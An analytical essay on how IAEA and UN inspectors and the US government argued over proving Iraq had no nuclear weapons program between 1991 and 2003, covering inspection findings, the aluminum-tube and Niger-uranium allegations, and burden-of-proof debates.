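# Proving a negative: the evidentiary standard for declaring no nuclear weapons program

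## Iraq, the inspectors and the resolutions, 1991 to 2003

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that after three months of inspections the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States held that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and that Iraq had not done so. US forces invaded Iraq on 19 March.

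Iraq hid a large nuclear program in the 1980s, and inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s. From the end of 1998 to late 2002, they inspected nothing there except some sealed uranium.

### The two inspectorates

The IAEA uses checks called safeguards to verify that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Iraq made that promise when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so it was already under safeguards before the Gulf War of 1991. After the war, the Security Council also gave the IAEA the much more intrusive job of finding and destroying Iraq's nuclear weapons program.

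A separate UN body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had earlier run the IAEA, became its chairman.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered the work of both UNMOVIC and the IAEA, which obscured a difference between their files. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, listed about 31,600 chemical munitions, 550 mustard gas bombs and 4,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons that the first round of inspections had failed to trace. UNMOVIC was responsible for all of these, and the IAEA had no comparable list of missing nuclear items.

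UNSCOM and the IAEA were never fully independent of each other. UNSCOM could designate extra sites for the IAEA to inspect, and it supplied the vehicles, radios and medics. When UNSCOM left Iraq, the IAEA had to leave too.

### The hidden program and its destruction

Before 1991 the IAEA verified the material and buildings that a state declared, and it had few ways to look for anything else. Jacques Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, acknowledged in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the system had enough loopholes for Iraq to run a secret weapons program undetected for a decade. Much of the work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center.

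Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687* on 3 April 1991. Paragraph 12 required Iraq to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, weapon-usable material, components, or any facilities for research or manufacture. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything it held in those categories. It also had to hand its weapon-usable material to the IAEA, accept urgent inspections, and let inspectors destroy, remove or "render harmless" the rest. The Council gave the IAEA 45 days to draw up a plan for this and 45 more to carry it out. The IAEA would then begin ongoing monitoring and verification, a long-term inspection system meant to deter and detect any restart of the program.

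Iraq's first declaration was only a few paragraphs long. It described only activities that the IAEA had already been inspecting before the war, according to Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, in the history *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Within weeks, inspectors were finding undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings before dawn and, after a standoff of several days in a parking lot, left with progress reports on the weapons program.

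The inspectors uncovered a very large program, which Squassoni compares to the Manhattan Project, with thousands of scientists working on several routes to weapons-grade material at once. It had not yet succeeded. In its report to the Council of 27 January 2003, the IAEA (2003) said Iraq had been at or near the threshold of producing highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, but there was no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by its own processes.

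Inspectors blew up the main nuclear buildings in April and May 1992. The destruction work, allotted 45 days, took nearly three years. Baute writes that by early 1994 it was practically complete and no weapon-usable material remained in Iraq.

Both Iraq and the inspectors destroyed evidence, which caused trouble later. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly got rid of equipment and documents, and IAEA teams afterwards had to dig in the desert to inventory the remains. The inspectors feared that the Council might end their mission early, so they destroyed some items before studying them properly. Kelley gives the example of rotors for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Without the rotors, there was no record of how far Iraq's designs had advanced.

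Inspectors learned more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former overseer of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and released many documents it had been withholding. By 1998 the IAEA considered the nuclear disarmament work essentially done, though it was still unsure how far the weapon design and centrifuge work had gone, how much foreign help Iraq had received, and whether Iraq had given up the program for good.

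Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998. UNSCOM decided to pull out, and the IAEA's inspectors left with it on 16 December, just before three days of US and British air strikes. For almost four years afterwards, the agency's only work in Iraq was a yearly check on the natural and low-enriched uranium it had left there under seal. Satellite photographs helped a little from the end of 1999, but Baute judges that they were far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on.

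### Resolution 1441 and the last inspections

In September 2002 President George W. Bush called on the UN to enforce its resolutions on Iraq and strongly implied that the United States would act if the UN did not. Iraq agreed within days to let inspectors return. On 8 November the Council adopted resolution 1441 by 15 votes to none. The full text is in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), and five of its provisions mattered most in the argument that followed:

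- Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, meaning a violation that goes to the heart of the ceasefire terms.
- Iraq gets "a final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations".
- Within 30 days Iraq must submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, including nuclear work that it says has nothing to do with weapons.
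- False statements or omissions in that declaration, "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully" in carrying out the resolution, count as a further material breach, which goes to the Council for assessment.
- Inspectors may enter any site without delay or conditions, and may interview anyone in private, outside Iraq if they choose.

Resolution 1441 closes by recalling the Council's earlier warnings of "serious consequences". It does not specify those consequences, and Council members continued to disagree about which violations would justify military action. The US interpretation depended on what Iraq itself was required to demonstrate.

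Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. On 7 December Iraq delivered its declaration of about 12,000 pages. The nuclear part filled seven volumes, six of them on the program before 1991. For the years since, Iraq declared only the use of radioisotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The IAEA found that the declaration's account of the old program did not differ substantively from the one Iraq had given it in 1998, and that it contained nothing new on the questions left open that year. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, called the gaps in the declaration another material breach.

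The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites and 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites. The nuclear inspectors went first to sites that had been important to the old program, then to sites where satellite images showed new construction. They wiped surfaces for traces of nuclear material, sampled rivers, drove radiation detectors along the roads and interviewed scientists. They also investigated specific allegations, including that Iraq had sought aluminum tubes for centrifuges and uranium from an African country.

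The inspectors ran out of time to verify Iraq's disarmament. At the Security Council meeting of 7 March 2003, Blix estimated that this would take "months", even with Iraq's active help, according to the United Nations (2003) summary. On 17 March the United States gave up seeking a vote on a further resolution. Inspections ended the same day, as Blix recorded in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003). The staff flew out on the 18th, and the war began on the 19th.

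After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the findings published with it, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991. It found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it.

### Four things that can be absent

The claim that Iraq has no nuclear weapons needs different evidence from the claim that it has no nuclear weapons program. At least four things could be absent from a country, and a search that settles whether one is absent can leave the others unresolved.

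A weapon is a finished device. Iraq never had one, as far as the IAEA could tell, even at the height of its effort.

Weapons material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside a nuclear weapon. Inspectors could check this material with unusual confidence because the enriched uranium that Iraq had planned to divert to a bomb was reactor fuel already listed in IAEA records. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public investigation of the war, reports that the agency accounted for all of that fuel and removed it.

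A nuclear weapons program is an organized effort to get a weapon, with staff, money, orders and places to work. It can be huge before it has a weapon or enough fissile material for one. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had thousands of people working on its program, but it had no bomb and had itself produced only a few grams of fissile material. Inspectors therefore have to look for purchases, documents and the movements of specialists as well as for uranium.

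The ability to start a program is the hardest of the four to remove, because engineers keep their knowledge after an enrichment plant is destroyed. In the winter of 2002–03 Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 214 people who had worked in the old program. The Iraq Survey Group later found that from about 1992 the government had moved many nuclear scientists into related jobs to preserve their skills, but that the country's capacity to rebuild still decayed. In 2003, therefore, Iraq had no program but had kept some of the means to begin one, which was the situation ongoing monitoring and verification was meant to address.

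The four are roughly nested, because a home-built weapon needs material, making the material takes a program, and a program needs people and equipment able to run it. Proof that the ability was gone would therefore settle nearly everything else, whereas a state with no finished bomb could still have the material, the program and the ability. A state that buys or steals weapons material ready-made is an exception, since it could skip most of the steps.

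### Burden, standard and completeness

Paragraph 22 of resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq. The ban on importing Iraqi goods would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, so the ban would stay if the evidence was inconclusive. Any of the five permanent members could also keep the ban in place by vetoing a finding that Iraq had complied.

However, Iraq could fail to qualify for sanctions relief without anyone having shown that it was armed. Blix made this distinction after the war, when UNMOVIC still had long lists of items that Iraq had never accounted for. According to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he told the Council that such items might exist, but that it was wrong to conclude they did merely because they were unaccounted for.

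By late January 2003, the IAEA had visited every site that it or any government had named as significant and had detected no banned nuclear activity. It still declined to give "credible assurance" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program, because the evidence did not yet meet its standard of proof, and said it expected to need a few more months. That standard was lower than certainty, since the agency had cautioned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide.

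The burden of proof and the standard of proof can change independently. Two governments could agree that Iraq must prove it has no nuclear weapons program and still disagree about how much proof is enough.

The last distinction is between a correct declaration, which is accurate in what it lists, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Even if every line of Iraq's few paragraphs of 1991 had been accurate, they would still have been worthless because they omitted the entire secret program. Inspectors check correctness by comparing the list with what is at the site. In December 2002, for example, IAEA inspectors visited the store near Tuwaitha that held Iraq's remaining uranium and found the seals and inventory intact. Inspectors have no such list for checking completeness, because they are looking for whatever the declaration omits, possibly in a building nobody has mentioned. The agency's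 main open question that winter was about completeness. Iraq had declared that its nuclear activities had not materially changed since the inspectors left in 1998, and the agency did not yet know whether it was leaving anything out.

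## What the IAEA claimed when it reported no evidence

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived a nuclear weapons program. He did not say that Iraq had no program. His statement described the results of the inspectors' search, and it could be true even if Iraq had hidden a program well.

The agency argued that there was now only a small gap between finding no evidence of a nuclear weapons program in Iraq and showing that none existed. It already knew Iraq's old program in detail when inspections resumed, and it had spent the winter checking both the sites and other governments' accusations. It thought it could reach a stronger conclusion with a few more months of work.

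### The picture of 1997

In October 1997, while Blix still ran the IAEA, the agency gave the Security Council its main account of Iraq's old nuclear program. The UN library lists the 95-page document as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997). In it, the agency wrote that it had a "technically coherent picture" of what Iraq had done.

Coherent here means that the pieces fitted together. Baute recalls that the inspection team grew confident once all its credible sources agreed. Some of the best sources were Iraq's own files. According to the 1997 report, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), papers that inspectors obtained in September and October 1991 gave them a comprehensive view of the part of the program code-named Petrochemical Project 3. Iraqi officials forcibly took back most of those papers for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed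 some.

Inspectors can test a picture of this kind by accounting for the uranium. Uranium that goes into a plant has to come out or stay in the pipes, so a shortfall means that the records are wrong or that someone has diverted material. The IAEA was still doing these calculations in April 2003, when its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) said that new information from Iraq had changed the estimate of the uranium left inside the plant at Al Jesira. This reduced the amount that the agency could not account for there.

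These checks work badly against a second program that shared nothing with the first, and the agency acknowledged this. In the passages that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, it gave "no absolute assurances" that Iraq's declaration was complete. It saw a possibility, "albeit remote", that Iraq had duplicate facilities inspectors had not detected, or activities outside what they knew of the program. It said that deciding how much of that uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement. It thought its investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns", but it refused to close the investigation and kept the right to follow up anything new.

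This explains why the agency kept asking about a program it had already destroyed. In November 1997 it was pressing Iraq on five matters that Iraq considered settled. It told the UN Security Council (1997) that resolving them would give further assurance that its account of the program was complete. Tracing an unexplained purchase from the 1980s, for example, might have led inspectors to a workshop they had never seen.

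ElBaradei summed up the IAEA's position on 27 January 2003 in a statement published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He said that when the inspectors left in December 1998, they were confident that they had not missed any significant component of the program, though they did not claim absolute certainty. The agency had been unable to reach any conclusion about the four years since then.

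When the IAEA returned to Iraq in November 2002, it had the fairly narrow task of finding out whether Iraq had rebuilt, since 1998, the nuclear program that inspectors had taken apart. Baute thinks four years was long enough to matter, given how much Iraq did between 1987 and 1990. But Iraq had far less to work with at the end of 1998 than at the end of 1986, and it was now under sanctions.

### From "to date" to "plausible indication"

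ElBaradei returned to the Council on 14 February with an update, also titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), and on 7 March with a speech, recorded verbatim in the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). The April report gave the position as of 17 March, when inspections stopped. The wording changed each time until March.

| Position on | Inspections | Locations | Finding |
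|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 139 | 106 | "no evidence that Iraq has revived its nuclear weapons programme" |
| 14 February | 177 | 125 | "no evidence of ongoing prohibited nuclear or nuclear related activities" |
| 7 March | 218 | 141 | "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival" of a program |
| 17 March | 237 | about 148 | the same as on 7 March |

In January ElBaradei qualified the finding with "to date". He said the agency should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program, barring exceptional circumstances and provided that Iraq gave "sustained proactive cooperation". In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, he stresses that the agency could not yet give Iraq "a clean bill of health".

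ElBaradei's forecast was bolder than it looks because he came close to promising what the answer would be. An inspector can promise an answer by the spring without knowing what he will find. Presumably ElBaradei thought that the work so far had made a bad surprise unlikely, but a skeptic could reply that the agency still had to show this.

The agency also submitted a longer written report that day, which the Acronym Institute reproduces in *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. In it, the agency said it had found no evidence at the sites it had visited, though some laboratory results were still to come. It had made no progress on the allegation that Iraq had tried to import uranium, and said it could not draw a conclusion without more specific information. It had no evidence of imports either, but it did not present that as a finding because it had been given almost nothing to examine.

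In February ElBaradei reported no evidence of "ongoing" prohibited nuclear activities. His statement covered more than weapons work, since the Council had forbidden Iraq all nuclear activity except the use of radioisotopes, but it applied only to the present. If Iraq had restarted its weapons program in 1999 and abandoned it in 2001, the statement would still have been true. ElBaradei added that the agency was still investigating several issues and could not yet reach a conclusion about them.

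ElBaradei also said that, in the agency's experience, it could assess the "presence or absence" of a nuclear weapons program even without the inspected state's full cooperation, particularly if inspectors had intrusive powers. But he added that Iraq's full cooperation would enable the agency to reach "the high degree of assurance required by the Security Council", given Iraq's record. This suggests that inspections without full cooperation might not have met the Council's standard, though he did not say how far short they would fall.

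The March statement added "or plausible indication". ElBaradei did not define the term, but he probably meant something weaker than evidence, a sign that gives inspectors a reason to look, such as a new roof in a satellite photograph or an order for a suspicious material. The sign becomes evidence if it holds up when they look. In January the agency could truthfully report no evidence while it still had serious leads to investigate. In March it also claimed that it had examined the main leads and that none of them still pointed credibly to a revived program.

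The word "plausible" in that sentence reflects a judgment by the agency. There had been plenty of indications, several of them from other governments, but the agency judged that they were no longer believable. Someone who weighed the same material differently could disagree, as Powell did within the hour. ElBaradei said that the agency was still reviewing the question of magnets and would continue to scrutinize the rest.

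His March forecast was also more guarded than the one in January, when he had promised credible assurance that there was no program. He now expected to provide an objective and thorough assessment of Iraq's nuclear-related capabilities "in the near future". However credible that assessment was, he said, the agency would keep re-evaluating Iraq through long-term monitoring.

The agency said in its April report that it had found no evidence but had not finished investigating whether Iraq had tried to revive the program between 1998 and 2002. With active Iraqi cooperation, it would have needed another two to three months from 17 March, until between mid-May and mid-June, to give credible assurance. Even then, "a degree of uncertainty" would have remained. The agency planned to address it through a reinforced system of ongoing monitoring and verification, which would also have allowed monitors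 to keep looking for past activity.

The most important gap was weaponization, the work of turning nuclear material into a working bomb. The agency had seen no indication of it after 1991 but said it needed more time to reach a definitive conclusion. If Iraq had bought highly enriched uranium abroad, weaponization would have been the only remaining obstacle to a bomb.

The agency kept to this position after the war. Baute wrote in June 2004 that nothing the Iraq Survey Group had done contradicted the IAEA's assessment. He still said that conclusions should "certainly not be drawn" until the agency's own team could return and finish its work.

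### What the inspectors looked at

The 237 inspections covered more than 1,600 buildings, and 27 of the locations were new to the agency. Teams averaging 14 inspectors and other experts carried out the inspections, the vast majority without warning. Iraq let the teams into every facility they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

In December 2002 the IAEA also surveyed Iraq's main watercourses for radioactive traces, collecting 91 samples of water, sediment, living matter and other material. The survey picked up radioisotopes from Iraq's permitted medical use, which the agency took as confirmation that the method was sensitive. This shows that the survey could detect isotopes that were present, but not that it would have detected a small centrifuge workshop, which need not release the same isotopes.

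Inspectors took 85 further samples around the country, including swipes from surfaces, and ran three air samplers. Over 75 days they made 125 radiation surveys, 42 of them at places the agency had never visited, and drove the survey vehicle about 8,000 kilometers.

Interviews were the weakest part of the search. The agency formally interviewed 17 people, and it chose both the people and the places. At first they refused to talk without an Iraqi official in the room. Later they agreed to come alone but wanted the conversation taped, and ElBaradei told the Council that they insisted on keeping the tapes. People who expect their government to hear the recording may not say much. Only two people agreed to private, untaped interviews, both shortly before 7 March. The agency had worked out how to interview Iraqis abroad but had not started, although it did speak to three exiles.

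The IAEA learned more from records. Iraq handed over more than 7,000 pages of documents. A team that included customs investigators and computer forensic specialists copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories. The agency was still analyzing this material when the war began.

Under a separate mandate from May 2002, the IAEA had also reviewed 9,965 communications about contracts for sales to Iraq, and found prohibited items in nine. Foreign governments had submitted these transactions for approval, so they were a poor guide to smuggling. Baute concedes that even combined with what the agency knew of secret purchases, they were far from enough to establish what was happening inside Iraq.

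ElBaradei also offered a different sort of evidence, reporting that Iraq's industrial capacity had deteriorated substantially at most sites because foreign support had ended, skilled staff had left and Iraq had not maintained its more sophisticated equipment. Only a few sites had improved. Inspectors accounted for all the critical machine tools they had tagged in earlier years. They also traced the group that had done all of Iraq's centrifuge research between 1987 and 1991. Less than a third of its staff still worked at its successor company, and the agency judged that the core of expertise had largely broken up.

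Evidence that Iraq lacked working machinery and experienced engineers was probably the strongest part of the IAEA's case. Such a shortage would hamper a program anywhere in the country, whereas finding nothing in one building reveals little about the building next door. The weak point is that the staffing figures came from a list Iraq had provided and from interviews with the centrifuge experts themselves.

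### Tubes, magnets and forged letters

Much of the suspicion that Iraq had restarted its program came from things it had tried to buy. The best known were high-strength aluminum tubes, which can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. Iraq admitted that it had tried and failed to buy such tubes between 2000 and 2002, but said it wanted them for 81-millimeter rockets.

The agency relayed Iraq's account in its written January report. Iraq said it had imported rockets with aluminum combustion chambers in the mid-1980s and used most of them in its war with Iran. In 1988 and 1989 it bought 160,000 tubes to make copies of the rockets. The tubes lacked a protective anodized coating, and bad storage and weather ruined most of them. Iraq salvaged about 20,000 and used roughly 13,000 in rockets. In 2000 it sought more tubes, this time with the coating.

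Inspectors visited the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets, took samples of the tubes, questioned staff and studied the contracts. They confirmed that the rocket program existed but still had to explain why Iraq had asked for such tight tolerances for the tubes' dimensions. In February ElBaradei said that the agency was still exploring whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

By 7 March the IAEA had the design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances for the tubes before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies had little success, and the project passed through several committees, each of which changed the specifications. The agency concluded that the tube purchases were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges, and that it was "highly unlikely" Iraq could have managed the considerable redesign needed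 to use the tubes in them.

Powell disputed this at the same meeting. He said a European country where Iraq had shopped for tubes had reported that the requirements were at least 50 percent more exact than usual for rocket casings. That country's experts had concluded that an unguided rocket could not justify them. But Powell was talking about what rockets need, and the agency was explaining why Iraq had asked for such precision, so both could be right if Iraqi committees had demanded more than their rockets required. The attempt to buy the tubes was illegal in either case, because resolution 687 banned the supply of arms components to Iraq.

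In its own text of the March speech, again titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency also judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could make centrifuge tubes itself. Iraq had plenty of high-strength aluminum, but it lacked experience with flow-forming machines, which shape tubes by rolling metal over a turning form, and the machines it had were of low quality. The passage is missing from the UN's verbatim record, so ElBaradei may have skipped it when he spoke.

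While investigating the tubes, inspectors found documents about purchases of carbon fiber, which Iraq had once used for centrifuge rotors. The fiber's specifications did not appear to suit rotors, and inspectors saw it being used for other purposes.

Magnets raised a similar question, because some centrifuges use a strong magnet in the rotor's bearing. Iraq had bought high-strength magnets since 1998 and declared 12 designs. The agency's experts examined samples and engineering drawings, and traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. They found that none of the declared magnets could go directly into a centrifuge bearing. This settled whether the declaration was correct, but it could not rule out a magnet that Iraq had left off the list.

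Iraq had also signed a contract in June 2001 for a magnet production line. The line had not arrived, and Iraqi documents and staff indicated that it never would. The IAEA's centrifuge experts thought it economically reasonable for Iraq to make magnets instead of importing them. The UN record omits the words that identify these experts, so the judgment appears to be Iraq's own. ElBaradei nonetheless said that Iraq probably had the expertise, from before 1991, to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. In April the agency reported that Iraq had not gained the ability to make them, and that it was still making inquiries with foreign manufacturers.

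The third allegation was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. It rested on documents that several governments had passed to the IAEA. The agency questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. Iraq suggested that the reports might have stemmed from an Iraqi official's visit to several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999. Inspectors compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with those of correspondence from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were forgeries, and outside experts agreed. CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003) mistakenly has "the governments of Iraq and Israel" denying the sale, where the UN record has Iraq and Niger.

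ElBaradei told the Council that "these specific allegations are unfounded". In April the agency added that a broader conclusion, that Iraq had never sought to import uranium, "could not automatically be extrapolated" from the forgeries. Iraq might have approached another seller, or approached Niger in a way that left other evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the tubes. If Iraq wanted them for rockets, it was not planning to make centrifuges out of them, but that has no bearing on whether it was making centrifuges out of something else. There was also a selection problem, because the agency could check governments' allegations and its own leads, but a well-hidden program might not have prompted any allegations.

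The allegations were a large part of the case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and that case weakened as inspectors found other explanations for the purchases. The agency had to rely on its searches and on the poor state of Iraq's factories and expertise for positive evidence that there was no program.

### The program the agency missed before 1991

Powell also objected more broadly, telling the Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been "just days away" from determining that Iraq had no nuclear program, and that "we soon found out otherwise". He said the agency was now reaching a similar conclusion.

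This overstated what ElBaradei had said. He had reported no evidence of a revival but had not concluded that there was no program. The objection still applies, though, because if the agency's inspections would have found nothing whether or not Iraq had a program, his exact wording hardly matters.

The agency acknowledged the earlier failure. In December 2002 remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2002), ElBaradei said the discoveries in Iraq after the Gulf War had made it "painfully clear" that the old verification system was inadequate.

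The agency replied that it now did a different job with different powers. Baute says the whole international community made a mistake in checking only what states declared, on the assumption that they would keep their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had been given even the broader access that the IAEA began to negotiate with ordinary states in 1997. After 1991, inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than that. They could go anywhere at any time, demand documents, question staff and test surfaces for microscopic particles of nuclear material.

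They also knew far more about Iraq. By 2002 the IAEA had years of records on Iraqi sites, equipment and personnel. Few of the people who had compiled them were left, and Baute writes that the director of the Iraq office was almost the only senior person remaining from the 1994–98 inspections. The agency made up for this by using its databases and bringing back former inspectors.

The fairest test of the reply is how the stronger inspections performed between 1991 and 1995, when Iraq was still hiding things. They did well at finding facilities but less well at finding plans and documents. According to Baute, inspectors had broadly uncovered the program long before Iraq's fuller declaration of 1995, and they destroyed the weapons center at Al Atheer while Iraq was still denying its purpose. But Iraq did not hand over many of its papers on centrifuges and weaponization, or give details of its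 attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel, until after Hussein Kamel's defection.

Given that record, the agency had good reason in 2003 to expect that it would notice a rebuilt enrichment industry. A small group working on bomb design would have been much harder to find, and the agency said it needed more time on weaponization.

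## The US demand that Iraq demonstrate its own disarmament

The United States held that because Iraq had agreed in 1991 to disarm, Iraq had to show that it had done so, and the inspectors were there to check what it showed them. It did not think the inspectors' failure to find anything was the right test. "Without cooperation, disarmament cannot be proven," John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, said on 27 January 2003, in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces.

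On this view, ElBaradei's report of no evidence was very weak evidence that Iraq had no nuclear program, because inspectors might find nothing whether the government was honest or deceitful. Only an honest government would also volunteer its records and scientists, so that cooperation was the behavior to look for.

### Three marks of cooperative disarmament

*What Does Disarmament Look Like?*, a short White House paper from January 2003, listed three marks of a state that has decided to disarm and wants others to be able to verify it. The decision comes from the highest political level. The government sets up national programs to dismantle the weapons and the plants that made them. It also cooperates fully with international verification, and its behavior is "transparent, not secretive".

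The White House paper drew its signs of cooperation from South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. "The true measure of cooperation is to answer questions without being asked," the White House wrote. South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, decided in 1989 to stop producing nuclear weapons and in 1990 to dismantle the existing ones. The country then opened its sites, files and staff to the IAEA. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, and by 1996 they had returned all the warheads to Russia. Kazakhstan also told the United States about more than 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and asked it to remove the material.

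The paper quoted with approval a 1994 IAEA article, which reported "no indications" that South Africa's initial inventory was incomplete. That wording is about as cautious as anything ElBaradei said about Iraq. The White House evidently did not object to a finding of no evidence as such. It accepted one for South Africa because the government there had first disclosed so much.

The White House said Iraq failed on all three marks. Saddam Hussein's son Qusay ran the concealment effort through the Special Security Organization. The National Monitoring Directorate, whose official job was to help the inspectors, warned sites of their visits and sent "minders" to intimidate witnesses. The December 2002 declaration omitted things Iraq should have explained.

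Ukraine and Kazakhstan were poor models for judging Iraq. Everyone knew they had Soviet warheads, so verification largely meant counting known weapons as they left. In Iraq, it was unclear whether there were any weapons to count. South Africa was a much closer match, since it had built its weapons in secret.

### Auditors and detectives

Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, gave the fullest defense of the policy in a speech in New York on 23 January, published by the Pentagon as *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Speech on Iraq Disarmament* (2003). "It is not the job of inspectors to disarm Iraq," he said. He argued that inspectors could confirm that a willing country had disarmed, and could do so fairly quickly if it cooperated. But they could not be expected to uncover what a hostile government was hiding, because that would make them "not inspectors, but detectives".

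Wolfowitz compared the inspectors to auditors. When an auditor discovers a gap in the books, the person or institution under audit has to explain it, and the auditor does not have to prove where the embezzler put the money. Wolfowitz said it was likewise unreasonable to expect a few hundred inspectors to search every hiding place in a country the size of France, even if Iraq were not moving anything.

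The comparison is useful for deciding who has to explain a discrepancy, but less useful for deciding what to conclude if nobody explains it. An auditor who gets no explanation refuses to approve the accounts, but has not shown that anyone stole the money, which might have gone on an expense that someone forgot to record. Wolfowitz assumed there had been a theft when he called the person an embezzler.

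Colin Powell made the same argument to the Security Council in *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (2003), his speech of 5 February. "This Council placed the burden on Iraq to comply and disarm," he said, adding that inspectors "are not detectives". He asked whether they were supposed to search the house of every official, party member and scientist in the country. Powell also said Iraq had factories for biological agents mounted on perhaps 18 trucks, and asked how long inspectors would need to find even one among the thousands of trucks on Iraqi roads.

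Wolfowitz's audience pressed him on what evidence would count in Iraq's favor. Michael Gordon of the New York Times pointed out that the IAEA had provisionally accepted Iraq's explanation of the aluminum tubes. Wolfowitz conceded that the United States might be "misinformed on some things", but said that only openness like South Africa's could reveal this. Without it, he said, nobody could tell whether the inspectors had seen the real tubes or a facade built to support Iraq's story.

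This answer guards the United States against deception, but if inspectors cannot trust what they see until the Iraqi government has proved its good faith, the months they spent checking the tubes could not help Iraq, whatever they found. Another questioner, Karen DeYoung, asked why Washington was giving inspectors sensitive intelligence about sites if finding weapons was not their job, and whether the lack of results meant that the intelligence was wrong. Wolfowitz replied that resolution 1441 called for the intelligence to be shared and that inspectors could use it to check whether apparent compliance was genuine. He did not say whether the failure to find weapons had made him doubt the intelligence.

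### The inspectors' own presumption

UN inspectors also placed the burden of proof on Iraq. On 25 November 2002, two days before inspections resumed, Blix told the Security Council that if Iraq said it had no banned programs, it must give "convincing documentary or other evidence", according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2002). The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof* reported that the inspectors would assume Iraq had weapons of mass destruction unless it could prove otherwise. This summary of Blix's position was stronger than the remarks the newspaper quoted from him.

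Blix's practical reason for putting the burden on Iraq was that Iraq held the evidence. "They have the budgets. They have the archives," he told reporters. He also said that producing mustard gas is not like producing marmalade, and that one expects the makers to keep some track of it.

He went further on 9 January, in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (2003). A court may acquit a person accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, he said, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence to convince others that they are gone. Budgets, letters of credit, production and destruction records, or interviews with people who were free to talk would all qualify. Inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq "cannot prove the negative".

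Blix and the US government therefore agreed that Iraq bore the burden of proof, but disagreed about what to conclude when it failed to meet it. For Blix, the inspectors would then have to report that the absence of an item "is not assured", and the issue would remain unresolved. He made this point both before and after the war. On 14 February, in *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003), he told the Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for and that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". Nine days earlier, Powell had told the Council that Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, which he called a conservative estimate.

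### The premises of the argument

Put together, the speeches and the White House paper make an argument with four premises:

1. Iraq has lied about its weapons so often that its word is worth nothing.
2. The Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and to cooperate, and Iraq accepted.
3. Iraq once had weapons and materials that it cannot account for.
4. Iraq is too large for inspectors to search against the will of its government.

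If all four premises are true, a search that finds nothing leaves the question open, and Iraq has to settle it. But it does not follow that Iraq is armed, and some of the premises hold much better than others in the nuclear field.

Iraq had a record of deceit about its nuclear program, but it was wrong to infer that the program still existed. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended it in 1991. Wolfowitz noted that Iraq revised its nuclear declaration four times within 14 months of first submitting it in April 1991. He also had a good argument about motive. Iraq had given up an estimated $100 billion to $200 billion in oil revenue over 12 years rather than comply with UN resolutions, and it is hard to see why a government with nothing to hide would do that.

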